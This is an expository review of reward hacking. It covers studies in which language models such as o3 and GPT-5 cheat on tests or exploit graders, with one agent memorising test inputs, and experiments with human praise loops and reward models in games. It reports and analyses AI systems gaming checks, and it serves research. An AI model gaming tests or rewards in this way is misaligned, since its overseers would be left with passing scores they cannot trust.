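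Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found no effect of model size on reward hacking. An AI grader scored medical answers against a checklist, and three stronger models reviewed its decisions. At first, all three rejected about 39 per cent of the points that the model being trained had newly won from the grader. This share rose by about 25 percentage points during training, whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. With a better grader, tested on the smallest model, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also found that a larger policy exploited a learned reward no more than a smaller one, but it notes that other internal results disagreed.

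The results may be mixed partly because a more capable model is better at both hacking and the task itself. Suppose a correct program and a successful hack earn the same reward. A weak model solves 10 per cent of the problems and succeeds at hacking 2 per cent of the time. A middling model solves 40 per cent and a strong one 95 per cent, and both succeed at hacking 90 per cent of the time. Only the middling model earns more by hacking, so hacking rises with capability and then falls. On harder problems, the strong model would solve fewer and would also gain by hacking.

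*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) has evidence for part of this. Two small models solved problems honestly for a while, then returned to hacking. When the researchers gave them easier problems, the model that solved more of them stayed honest, while the other still returned to hacking. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. But this doesn't explain the results of Yao and colleagues, whose reward favoured refusing over a good answer.

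### Comparing finished models

Many other studies test models that companies have already trained. In Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini's *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, though two newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of one set of tasks. On another set, its rate fell from 92 to 1 per cent when the prompt included an instruction to stop and report faulty tests.

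Models of similar ability also hacked at different rates in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gave 13 models office-style computing tasks with shortcuts available. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 87.9 per cent of the tasks and took illegitimate shortcuts in 11.8 per cent of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5 per cent and took none. Two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training differed even more. The one later trained mainly by reinforcement learning hacked in 13.9 per cent of runs, and the one later trained mostly on example answers hacked in 0.6 per cent. Because of such differences, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, does not infer a general effect of size from comparisons between models.

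In *SpecBench*, stronger coding agents had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. The gap may partly reflect lack of skill, since a weak agent can pass simple tests without cheating and still fail to make the parts work together. The worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Stronger models may hack less often, but Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that they hack in more sophisticated ways.

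### When a model passes the test

Models can hack on harder tasks even when they don't on easier ones. Thaman made the tasks harder without adding any shortcuts, and all 13 models hacked more. Claude Opus 4.5's hacking rate rose from 0 to 1.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0 to 1.8 per cent. These two increases are too small to be conclusive on their own, but the pattern across the models is clear.

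What the model can see also matters. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR suggests the rate was higher on the second set because the model could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

*SimHack* (2026) predicts, before training starts, when detectable reward hacking will begin. Its predictions carried over to other model sizes and learning rates, though it is better at ranking training plans by risk than at forecasting every detail.

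Beigi and colleagues looked for warning signs during training. They asked the model whether programs that cheated the tests were correct, whether a limited test would accept them, and how they got through. The model became good at answering all three questions about 40 training steps before it began to hack regularly. Twenty steps later, versions that had answered well while hacking less than 5 per cent of the time were hacking 37 per cent of the time.

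They also replaced the flawed tests with sound ones after the model learned to hack. Its hacking rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent, so an ordinary test would have found little wrong, but the model could still explain the exploits about as well as before. When they restored the flawed tests, the model was hacking regularly again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

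## Human trainers whose praise can be collected by doubling back

A live trainer's praise and scolding can also add up to a net-positive loop. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, looked for such loops by asking people to train a virtual dog. The yard is a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner, and the door of the house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The trainer has to teach the dog to reach the door by the path, which takes four steps.

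After each step, the trainer responds on a sliding scale. A mild electric shock counts as −1, "Bad dog" as −0.5, doing nothing as 0, "Good dog!" as +0.5 and a few treats as +1.

Suppose a trainer says "Good dog!" for each correct step along the path, gives treats at the door, scolds each step into or within the garden, and praises the dog for coming out again. Each praise is worth 0.5 points, each scolding −0.5, and the treats 1. Walking straight to the door earns 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 points. But the dog can go up, up and right along the path, then down twice through the garden, and left to where it started. This loop earns four praises and two scoldings, for a net gain of 1 point. If the dog has unlimited time and doesn't discount future rewards, it earns more by repeating the loop forever than by ever going in.

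Harsher punishment barely helps. Replacing the two scoldings with shocks would only bring the loop's total reward to zero. If the trainer gives treats for the four good steps, even shocks, the heaviest punishment on the scale, are not enough, because two of them take away only 2 of the 4 points.

In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs take one step, which covered every possible step in the yard. The researchers added up each person's responses along the six-step loop. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20. The trainers also thought that later rewards matter to dogs. About nine in ten said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing.

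Those trainers never saw a dog walk the loop, so they might have responded differently to a single dog they knew. In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days. The dog followed a script in which it improved whatever the trainer did, walked perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. The total was still positive for 24 of the 37 trainers, with an average of +0.67. It was lower partly because trainers had begun to praise correct steps less as the dog improved.

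### Praise as a comment on the step

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to comment on an action. A trainer says "Good dog!" to tell the dog that the step was right, and expects the dog to want to take the right steps. A dog that understood praise this way would gain nothing from a second lap, because the praise would only repeat what it already knew.

A loop alone doesn't prove this, because people also create loops by oversight. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote one into the reward formula for their bicycle, even though they knew the agent would maximise that reward. The theory also doesn't account for all the trainers. In the first experiment, 17 people praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the theory predicts. But another 17 praised almost any step that kept the dog on the path, even one that led away from the door. With these trainers, the dog could collect praise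 by walking back and forth without entering the garden. Most of these trainers had mentioned getting to the house when they described the task beforehand, so they had probably understood it.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence, because this time the dogs learned from the feedback. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained one of six learning algorithms for ten game days. Four of the algorithms maximised the feedback as reward, while the other two treated it as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted.

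People could teach the whole task to the algorithms that treated feedback as evidence. Dogs controlled by reward-maximising algorithms learned to stay on the path, but many kept collecting praise there instead of going inside. These algorithms were capable of learning the task, since simulated trainers taught it to all six algorithms by giving a large reward at the door and punishing the dog for entering the garden or walking backwards.

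The trainers could see that their dogs weren't going in, yet they praised the steps along the path as much as other trainers did. In one experiment, the algorithms that planned ahead were better at exploiting praise for those steps than the simpler reward-maximisers, yet they received slightly more of it. Trainers behaved much the same way when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. Their continued praise fits the idea that praise is a comment, although some trainers may not have worked out why the learner was going back. A designer can't count on trainers to notice a loop and remove it.

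Trainers do eventually give less praise if the dog keeps performing well. In another of the 2019 experiments, 41 people trained a scripted dog that performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. Their feedback for the loop then totaled +0.19 on average, which was indistinguishable from zero. However, the trainers were still praising individual steps along the path, and a dog that had started to exploit the praise would never have performed perfectly for seven days.

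Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, explain why it is laborious to remove by hand the loops that let a learner collect praise by doubling back. A trainer who feeds a pigeon for each step towards a button also has to punish every step back, and longer tasks offer more ways to retreat. If praise works only as reward, the trainer also has to keep giving it, because a learner that acts for the praise has no reason to carry on when the trainer leaves.

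### Positive circuits

Bradley Knox, who later led the survey of driving rewards, came across the same problem while training software agents. He and Peter Stone had developed TAMER, which lets a person train an agent by pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it. Lambert counts it among the first methods to resemble modern RLHF. TAMER learns to predict how much reward the person would give for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER spreads the credit or blame from each key press over the last few actions.

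Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked back at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on a simulated car. All but one gave more reward than punishment over the session, and the exception gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines per game gave more reward than punishment.

If most feedback is positive, there will probably be a net-positive loop somewhere in the task, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. It does most harm when reaching the goal ends the episode, because the agent then loses all the praise it could still have collected. Suppose a circuit earns an average of 0.5 points per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying in it for ever is worth:

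0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

If the steps towards the goal also earn 0.5 each, the trainer would have to give more than 50 points at the goal to make finishing worthwhile, however near or far it is. With one point per key press, that means more than 50 presses. The total depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Value of earning 0.5 per step for ever |
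|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 50 |
| 1 | Unlimited |

Knox and Stone first tested this with the simulated car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They took the reward predictions that TAMER had learned from each of the 19 trainers and used them as fixed reward functions for new agents. With a discount factor of 1, agents got the worst possible result for all 19 reward functions, failing to reach the top before the episode was cut off at 400 steps. With a factor of 0.99, they did equally badly for 18 of the 19. The researchers watched five of the agents trained with a factor of 1, and all five were going round a circuit. These agents were also collecting more predicted praise than the agents that reached the top.

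But the original trainers had trained agents that considered only immediate reward, and might have given different feedback to agents that looked further ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people trained a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. They randomly assigned each person an agent with one of the five discount factors in the table. The higher the factor, the less often the robot reached the water.

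Of the 42 trainers, 35 (83.3 per cent) created at least one positive circuit, though an earlier summary in the same paper gives 86.6 per cent. Even among those who gave more punishment than reward, half created one. The seven who avoided circuits were all quite harsh, giving less than 0.63 points of reward for each point of punishment.

With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward. This and the 2019 finding by Ho and colleagues, that trainers don't adapt to a learner that exploits their praise, can both be true. Ho and colleagues looked at praise for correct steps, while Knox and Stone compared all reward with all punishment. A robot that wanders gives its trainer more to punish, even if the trainer still praises every correct move.

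A trainer could remove every circuit by punishing every step, since the robot would then have to reach the goal to end the punishment. Knox and Stone reject this as a general method because there may be other ways to end the episode. In a later experiment, they added a black pit closer to the start than the water. If falling in ends the episode, a robot punished at every step should head for the pit, like the robots that crash to escape further penalties.

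### Counting only immediate reward

TAMER avoids positive circuits by using a discount factor of 0, so the agent has no reason to walk through the garden for later praise. A less extreme factor can also work. With the illustrative scores for the dog, circling the six-step loop forever is worth about 17 points at a factor of 0.99, against 2.5 for going straight in. At 0.7, going straight in is the dog's best option.

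Other designers had already used low discount factors, apparently without identifying why they helped. Knox and Stone found that earlier systems trained by people mostly used factors between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas programmers who write their own reward functions rarely go below 0.9. One system for controlling an artificial arm used 0.99, but it made a decision every 5 milliseconds. A reward one second away was therefore 200 steps away and counted for only about 13 per cent (0.99²⁰⁰) of its full value.

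A short-sighted agent makes more work for the trainer, who has to teach the right action in every situation because the agent can't learn that the water is worth reaching and then find its own way there. The trainer also has to score right steps above wrong ones. If the trainer praises every step on the path equally, even a short-sighted agent has no reason to prefer walking towards the door over walking away from it.

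### Sending the agent back to the start

Knox and Stone also tried removing the robot's reason to avoid the goal, which was that reaching it ended the praise. When the robot reached the water, it now went back to the start and kept earning reward, and the training algorithm treated the whole session as one continuous task.

In the dog's yard, this would make the straight route much better than circling. A dog that returns to the start after each visit to the door earns 2.5 points every four steps, or 0.625 per step. The six-step loop earns about 0.17 per step, and the best shortcut, which goes through a single garden tile, earns 0.25. If a trainer adds the same amount to every reward, the best policy stays the same in a continuous task, but in a task that ends at the goal, the extra points favour staying away from it.

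The repair worked in the maze. With a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of the 23 trainers got the robot to the water five times within 300 steps. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent from human reward alone.

They then blocked the usual route just before the water to test what the successful robots had learned. Nine of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 with a factor of 0.9 and none with a lower factor. The robots with a factor of 0.99 had apparently learned something about where the water was, as well as which moves their trainers liked.

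The success depended on the maze being small. With only 30 squares, the training algorithm could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times between moves. In a larger task it would have to concentrate on squares near the agent. When Knox and Stone imposed that restriction in the maze, the average number of steps the robot took to first reach the water rose from 93 to 272. The algorithm starts by valuing every square at zero. Praise soon raises the value of the squares the robot has visited, so it tends to stay among them and not get near enough to the water for the trainer to reward it there. Making the task continuous doesn't fix this failure of exploration.

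The restriction had the opposite effect in the maze with the pit when episodes ended at the pit or the water. More restricted robots than unrestricted ones, which could recalculate every square, reached the water ten times. Knox and Stone suspect that the restricted robots were worse at finding the positive circuits. The 2019 experiments with dogs are consistent with this, since algorithms that were better at maximising reward were generally harder for people to train.

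Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted agents for practical use and continuous tasks for research. Both approaches still treat praise as reward and only limit how much the agent can gain by collecting it.

### Feedback relative to current behaviour

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that praise for an action depends on how the learner has been behaving, so it isn't a fixed score for that action. They asked people to train a virtual dog that was already bad, all right or good at reaching a goal without crossing certain squares. The bad dog walked straight across them, the all-right dog made an unnecessarily long detour, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. After two runs of its usual behaviour, every dog made the long detour.

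On a scale from −50 to 50, trainers of a bad dog gave the first step of that detour an average of +9.8, while trainers of a good dog gave it −10.8. A reward function that gives each step one fixed number can't match both groups' feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the learner can expect from state s if it behaves as usual. Q(s, a) is the return if it takes action a first and then behaves as usual. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose crossing the forbidden squares is worth 2 points, the long detour 5 and the shortest permitted route 8. The detour then has an advantage of 5 − 2 = +3 for a bad dog, which usually crosses the forbidden squares, and 5 − 8 = −3 for a good dog, which usually takes the shortest permitted route. An action the learner already takes every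 time has an advantage of zero, so praise should fade as the behaviour becomes routine.

Advantage only roughly matches the feedback real trainers give. The all-right dog had taken the detour before, so the detour's advantage was zero, but trainers gave it −18.3. In the 2019 experiment, trainers were still praising a dog's correct steps after seven perfect days.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into a training method called COACH. Positive feedback from the trainer makes the agent's latest action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. COACH doesn't estimate how much praise the agent could collect in future, so the agent has nothing to gain by going back for more. A generous trainer needn't mislead it either, because in the theory behind COACH, extra praise that is the same for every action in a given situation cancels out on average. But if the trainer praises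 steps towards and away from the door equally, the agent can't tell which is right.

A small wheeled robot trained with COACH saw through a camera and chose an action every 33 milliseconds. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. To teach it to drive to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave one large reward on arrival. COACH applied that reward to the long series of actions leading up to it, and the robot could then find the cylinder without the ball.

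TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours and kept forgetting earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer used a burst of rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, then taught it to drive forwards when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then drove forwards. TAMER had predicted a large reward for staying, so the small reward lowered that prediction below its prediction for driving. With COACH, any positive reward makes staying more likely.

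The result is promising, but the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and deliberately reduced the praise as the robot improved. The method is guaranteed to settle on a good policy, though not always the best one, if the feedback equals the advantage or differs from it by the same amount for every action in a given situation. A trainer would need to know the agent's policy to give exactly that feedback, but can only guess the policy by watching the agent.

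The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still separates the two methods along these lines, classing TAMER as replacing the task's reward with predicted human reward and COACH as guiding the policy directly.

### Recent studies with human feedback

Two studies from 2025 suggest that people's feedback is still too positive and too inconsistent to use as an ordinary reward. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), 14 people watched recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. The robot failed in half of the recordings each person saw, yet people gave an average of 1.71 positive responses for each negative one, and 2.65 when the robot had a cuter face with larger eyes. The difference between the faces could be due to chance (p = 0.061), but feedback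 was mostly positive with either face.

Eggers and colleagues also changed TAMER so that it sometimes turns praise into punishment if the trainer has been praising bad actions. In a small grid world, with two-thirds of the feedback positive, the altered version earned higher returns than the original, though its returns stayed below zero for all ten episodes. The change needs a separate, correct reward to identify bad actions, and an agent with access to such a reward could learn from it directly.

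*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used a larger set of live feedback, collected in 2024 for an earlier system called GUIDE. Fifty people watched agents learn three visual games, including bowling and hide-and-seek, and scored them continuously from −1 to 1. GUIDE added these scores to the game's own reward for success, so the agents never depended on praise alone. When the people left, GUIDE used a model trained to predict their scores instead.

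Ji and Chen found that people often gave similar behaviour very different scores. They suggest that trainers reward an agent for trying at first and later expect results, which would fit the experiment with bad and good dogs. However, their plots of individual trainers' scores can't rule out inattention.

Their solution assumes a person's standards stay roughly constant for five seconds. They compare every pair of the ten scores from each five-second period, which gives 45 comparisons, and treat two scores as equal if the difference is less than 5 per cent of the range. They then train a reward model on these comparisons instead of the raw scores. Combining the models from all 50 people worked best, and in the harder games the resulting agents did better than agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts.

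This training took place after the people had left, so the study doesn't show how they would have responded to an agent that exploited their praise. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts trained agents live, but they compared examples of behaviour rather than praising or scolding the agents.

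## Reward models learned from comparisons, and the Pong agent that would not score

When a person only chooses between two clips, they don't give the agent points that it could accumulate by doubling back. But the training algorithm still needs a reward at every step, so a reward model estimates those rewards from the person's choices. Its estimates are unreliable where the choices provide little evidence, and training pushes the agent towards situations where the estimates are too high.

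### From choices to rewards

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. They asked people for comparisons instead of scores because the comparisons were more consistent.

Three processes run side by side. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard training algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the predicted reward. In the second, the system shows a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip or calls a tie, and the system discards any pair the person can't judge. In the third, the system trains the reward model to predict the person's choices, and the first process then uses the updated model.

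The reward model gives every step in a clip a number. If the numbers add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here exp(R) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power R. Two clips with equal totals each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The first clip's chance rises to 73 per cent if its total is 1 point higher, and to 95 per cent if it is 3 points higher. The gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win in much the same way.

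Training lowers a loss that measures how badly the model predicted the choices:

loss = −(μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P))

If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5. When the model gives the first clip a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose it and 1.31 if the person chose the other. To reduce the loss, training raises the predicted rewards in clips that people chose and lowers them in clips that people rejected.

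Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, to limit how much a single mistaken answer could distort the rewards. They averaged several reward models and mostly asked about pairs on which the models disagreed, though on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. People took between 30 minutes and 5 hours to make the comparisons for each task, and these comparisons covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience.

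### The endless rally

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In one test, they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning instead of throughout training. In that test, the agent playing Pong, a tennis-like game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. The result was extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

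Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the change in the agent's behaviour during training. The early comparisons covered only the situations an untrained agent gets into, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. Human error can't explain the failure, because the comparisons came from a program that always preferred the clip with more game points.

A player in Pong wins a point by getting the ball past the opponent and loses one by missing it. An untrained agent misses most balls, so its clips probably show many lost points and very few won. Suppose the reward model learns to give −1 for a miss and 0 for everything else, including a winning shot. A game ends when one player has 21 points:

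| Result | Points won minus points lost | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wins 21–5 | +16 | −5 |
| Endless rally | 0 | 0 |
| Agent loses 5–21 | −16 | −21 |

The endless rally now scores higher than a comfortable win, and even a 21–0 win would only equal it. More exploration during training wouldn't help, because the agent would get no predicted reward for hitting a winning shot. The reward model needed comparisons that included winning shots, but the agent had to play better before its clips could show any.

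The full method collects comparisons throughout training. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons from the untrained agent, then more at a gradually falling rate. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 so that new comparisons had enough weight. Once an agent had learned to rally, the new comparisons would therefore include clips of rallies and an occasional winning shot, and the reward model could learn the difference. With 3,300 comparisons spread over training, agents matched or nearly matched those trained on Pong's real score.

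This correction comes only after the agent has reached the new situation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a reward model should also be accurate about situations the agent has never visited, so that it draws the agent toward good ones and away from bad ones. The paper reports no known principled way to achieve this, since neural networks usually predict well only on data similar to their training data. In Pong, the delay wastes a few games. It would matter more if the agent had to do something dangerous before anyone could label it as bad.

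### A constant that comparisons can't determine

Even an unlimited number of these comparisons would leave one number undetermined. Suppose every clip has k steps, and somebody adds a constant c to the reward at every step. Both totals rise by kc, so the predicted probability becomes:

exp(R₁ + kc) / (exp(R₁ + kc) + exp(R₂ + kc)) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The factor exp(kc) appears in every term and cancels. With clips of 25 steps and a constant of 0.1, each clip gains 2.5 points, but the prediction and the loss stay the same. Training therefore does not favor one constant over another.

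The agent, however, adds up rewards over whole episodes, which may differ in length. For example, a robot could reach its goal in 10 steps and earn 5 points, or crash on the first step and lose 2. Either outcome ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 100 steps. The robot could also delay and reach the goal on the 100th step.

| Constant added to each step | Goal on step 10 | Goal on step 100 | Crash on step 1 |
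|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 6 | 15 | −1.9 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | −2 |
| −0.1 | 4 | −5 | −2.1 |
| −1 | −5 | −95 | −3 |

If the constant is above zero, the robot does best by delaying reaching the goal. If it is below about −0.78, the robot does best by crashing at once, which is early termination. Going straight to the goal is best only when the constant is between those values. Yet all four rows fit the human choices equally well.

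Christiano and colleagues knew that comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, and they shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. This shift is not necessarily a good one. If a batch has 99 ordinary steps worth 0 and one lost point worth −1, the average is −0.01, and after the shift an ordinary step earns +0.01. If the batch has a won point instead of a lost one, an ordinary step loses 0.01. Over 1,000 ordinary steps, the same behaviour would earn a total reward of +10 in the first case and −10 in the second.

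Their experiments avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. A simulated robot that fell over received a penalty and carried on. In the Atari games, the agent got no signal that it had lost a life or that the game had ended. The game restarted, so the agent experienced one continuous episode. If every episode in the robot example lasted 100 steps, each return would change by 100c and their order would stay the same.

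They gave a different reason for the change: the rule for ending an episode can reveal the task. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from human feedback and demonstrations, an agent can solve some common test tasks even if the reward model has learned only whether rewards should be positive or negative. In CartPole, for example, the episode ends when a pole falls off balance, so any constant positive reward teaches the agent to keep the pole up. A reward model could therefore appear to work when it has learned nothing else from people. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to learn from comparisons in such a task.

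Removing the endings can also cause problems. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, treated nine games as continuous in this way. In one of them, Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to surface. A small penalty replaced the end of the game, and the agent more than offset it by using the time to shoot enemies. It averaged 500 points, while a similar agent trained on the real score averaged 12,400. The agent also didn't learn from the comparisons how much it could earn by bringing divers to the surface.

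Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, suggest keeping episode endings and adding steps after them whose reward is always zero. One clip might then contain three ordinary steps, while another contains one ordinary step followed by two zero-reward steps. Adding a constant c to the reward for every ordinary step raises the first clip's total by 3c and the second's by c. The constant no longer cancels when the two clips are compared, so people's choices between them provide evidence about it.

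In small grid worlds with simulated choices, this brought the learned rewards closer to the right level but often left some bias towards or against ending the episode. The best policy was never to finish if the learned reward contained a loop that gained points overall, and to finish somehow if every loop lost points. Knox and colleagues compared agents that added up the learned rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the loops correctly predicted which would do better.

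The constant matters less for a language model that receives a single reward for a whole response, because it is added only once, however long the response is. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the constant can even differ between prompts without affecting the predicted choices.

### Frozen reward models in three games

Ibarz and colleagues tested their finished reward models by freezing the one from the most successful run of each game and using it to train a new agent from scratch. The original agents had started by imitating recordings of an expert player, then trained on up to 6,800 comparisons spread throughout the run.

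The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, though it should have had an easier time because its reward model was fully trained from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

The agents had learned to almost succeed. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent in Hero fired shots that barely missed a spider. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge seemed about to grab a key but didn't, and the one in Private Eye seemed about to catch a suspect.

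Near misses can score well because a comparison gives evidence about a clip's total reward but not about which step earned it. Suppose taking the key is worth 1 point, and the reward model gives 0.8 for approaching it and 0.2 for taking it. The total is right if the agent takes the key every time it approaches. But an agent that approaches ten times without taking the key collects 8 points. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned rewards generally matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and they attribute the hacking to this imprecise timing of rewards.

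When annotators keep comparing new clips, an exploit appears in those clips as soon as the agent uses it often. The annotators can then mark it as worse than real success, and the reward model lowers its value. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. With continuing feedback, the score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when many labels were wrong. Corrections were inevitably delayed because people labelled new clips only about every six hours.

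Fresh comparisons don't help if people keep favouring the wrong thing. Most of the comparisons in this study came from a program that used the game score, but in some runs human contractors supplied them throughout training. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors punished deaths, although the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes let the ball drop because it could easily hit the next one after the restart. If a hit is worth 1 point and a dropped ball loses 0.5, dropping one ball and hitting the next gains 0.5.

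The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues say that this created "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In all three games, agents trained on human comparisons did clearly worse than those trained on comparisons from the program. Some of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge came from plain mistakes, since people mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of pairs and that game is unusually sensitive to errors.

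### Means that count as ends

People often choose something because of what it will lead to, and a reward model learned from their choices may treat what they chose as valuable in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. That person may like the taste or may want to be healthy, and an assistant that sees only the choice can't tell which. It could go on serving vegetables to someone who would much rather have a healthier ice cream.

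They use a three-state task to show how much harm this can do. The agent waits in a common state, where it earns nothing. When it tries to leave, it has only a small probability of entering a stepping-stone state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where it earns a large reward and is sent back to the common state.

Let the goal be worth 100 points and the chance of leaving the common state be 1 in 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting, and earns 100 − 1 = 99 points. Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the stepping stone 5 points, a twentieth of the goal's reward:

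| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Go on to the goal each time | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | −1 | 5 |

The agent earns the most learned reward by staying on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. With these numbers, any learned reward above about 0.99 points for the stepping stone keeps it there. Such a small error is enough because the agent can collect that reward at every step but can rarely get back to the goal.

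Marklund and colleagues then prove that ordinary reward learning can produce this error. They assume that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the reward they expect afterwards, while the learning algorithm treats their judgments as based only on the reward in the clip. If people compare single steps from the same starting state, the learned reward for each state equals its value (the future reward a person expects from it) plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. The error remains even with unlimited comparisons.

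A learned reward equal to a state's value gives the agent reward at every step it stays on the stepping stone. Potential-based shaping wouldn't keep the agent there, because it gives reward only for changes in potential.

Marklund and colleagues saw this in the videos from the frozen reward models. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to get to the key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it walked back and forth below the window where the suspect was hiding. The agent can reach the top rung repeatedly, but completing the level ends the game.

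Their theory doesn't fit this case exactly. The frozen reward models seem to have come from runs in which a program compared the points scored within clips, so the comparisons didn't reflect anyone's expectations about the future. In some runs, the program also ranked expert play above the agent's early attempts, which could have added reward for places that experts pass through. But the imprecise timing of the learned rewards would be enough to put some of the key's reward on the ladder. The theorem about slight errors also applies only to the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one to future work.

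Rewarding the steps towards a goal can also be useful. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and an agent trained on their judgements did better than one trained on the real score. In the robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 comparisons made by a program did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it credited behaviour that usually came before success.

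Knox and colleagues give a more favourable account of what a reward model learns from people's choices, arguing that people judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best possible play. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step, and one two-step clip shows it walking towards its goal while another shows it walking away. The agent loses 2 points in both clips, but most people would prefer the first. A reward model fitted to such choices learns something close to the advantage, which MacGlashan and colleagues used to describe praise, but here it is measured against the best policy. The best action in each state then scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent gains nothing by staying on the ladder. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged.

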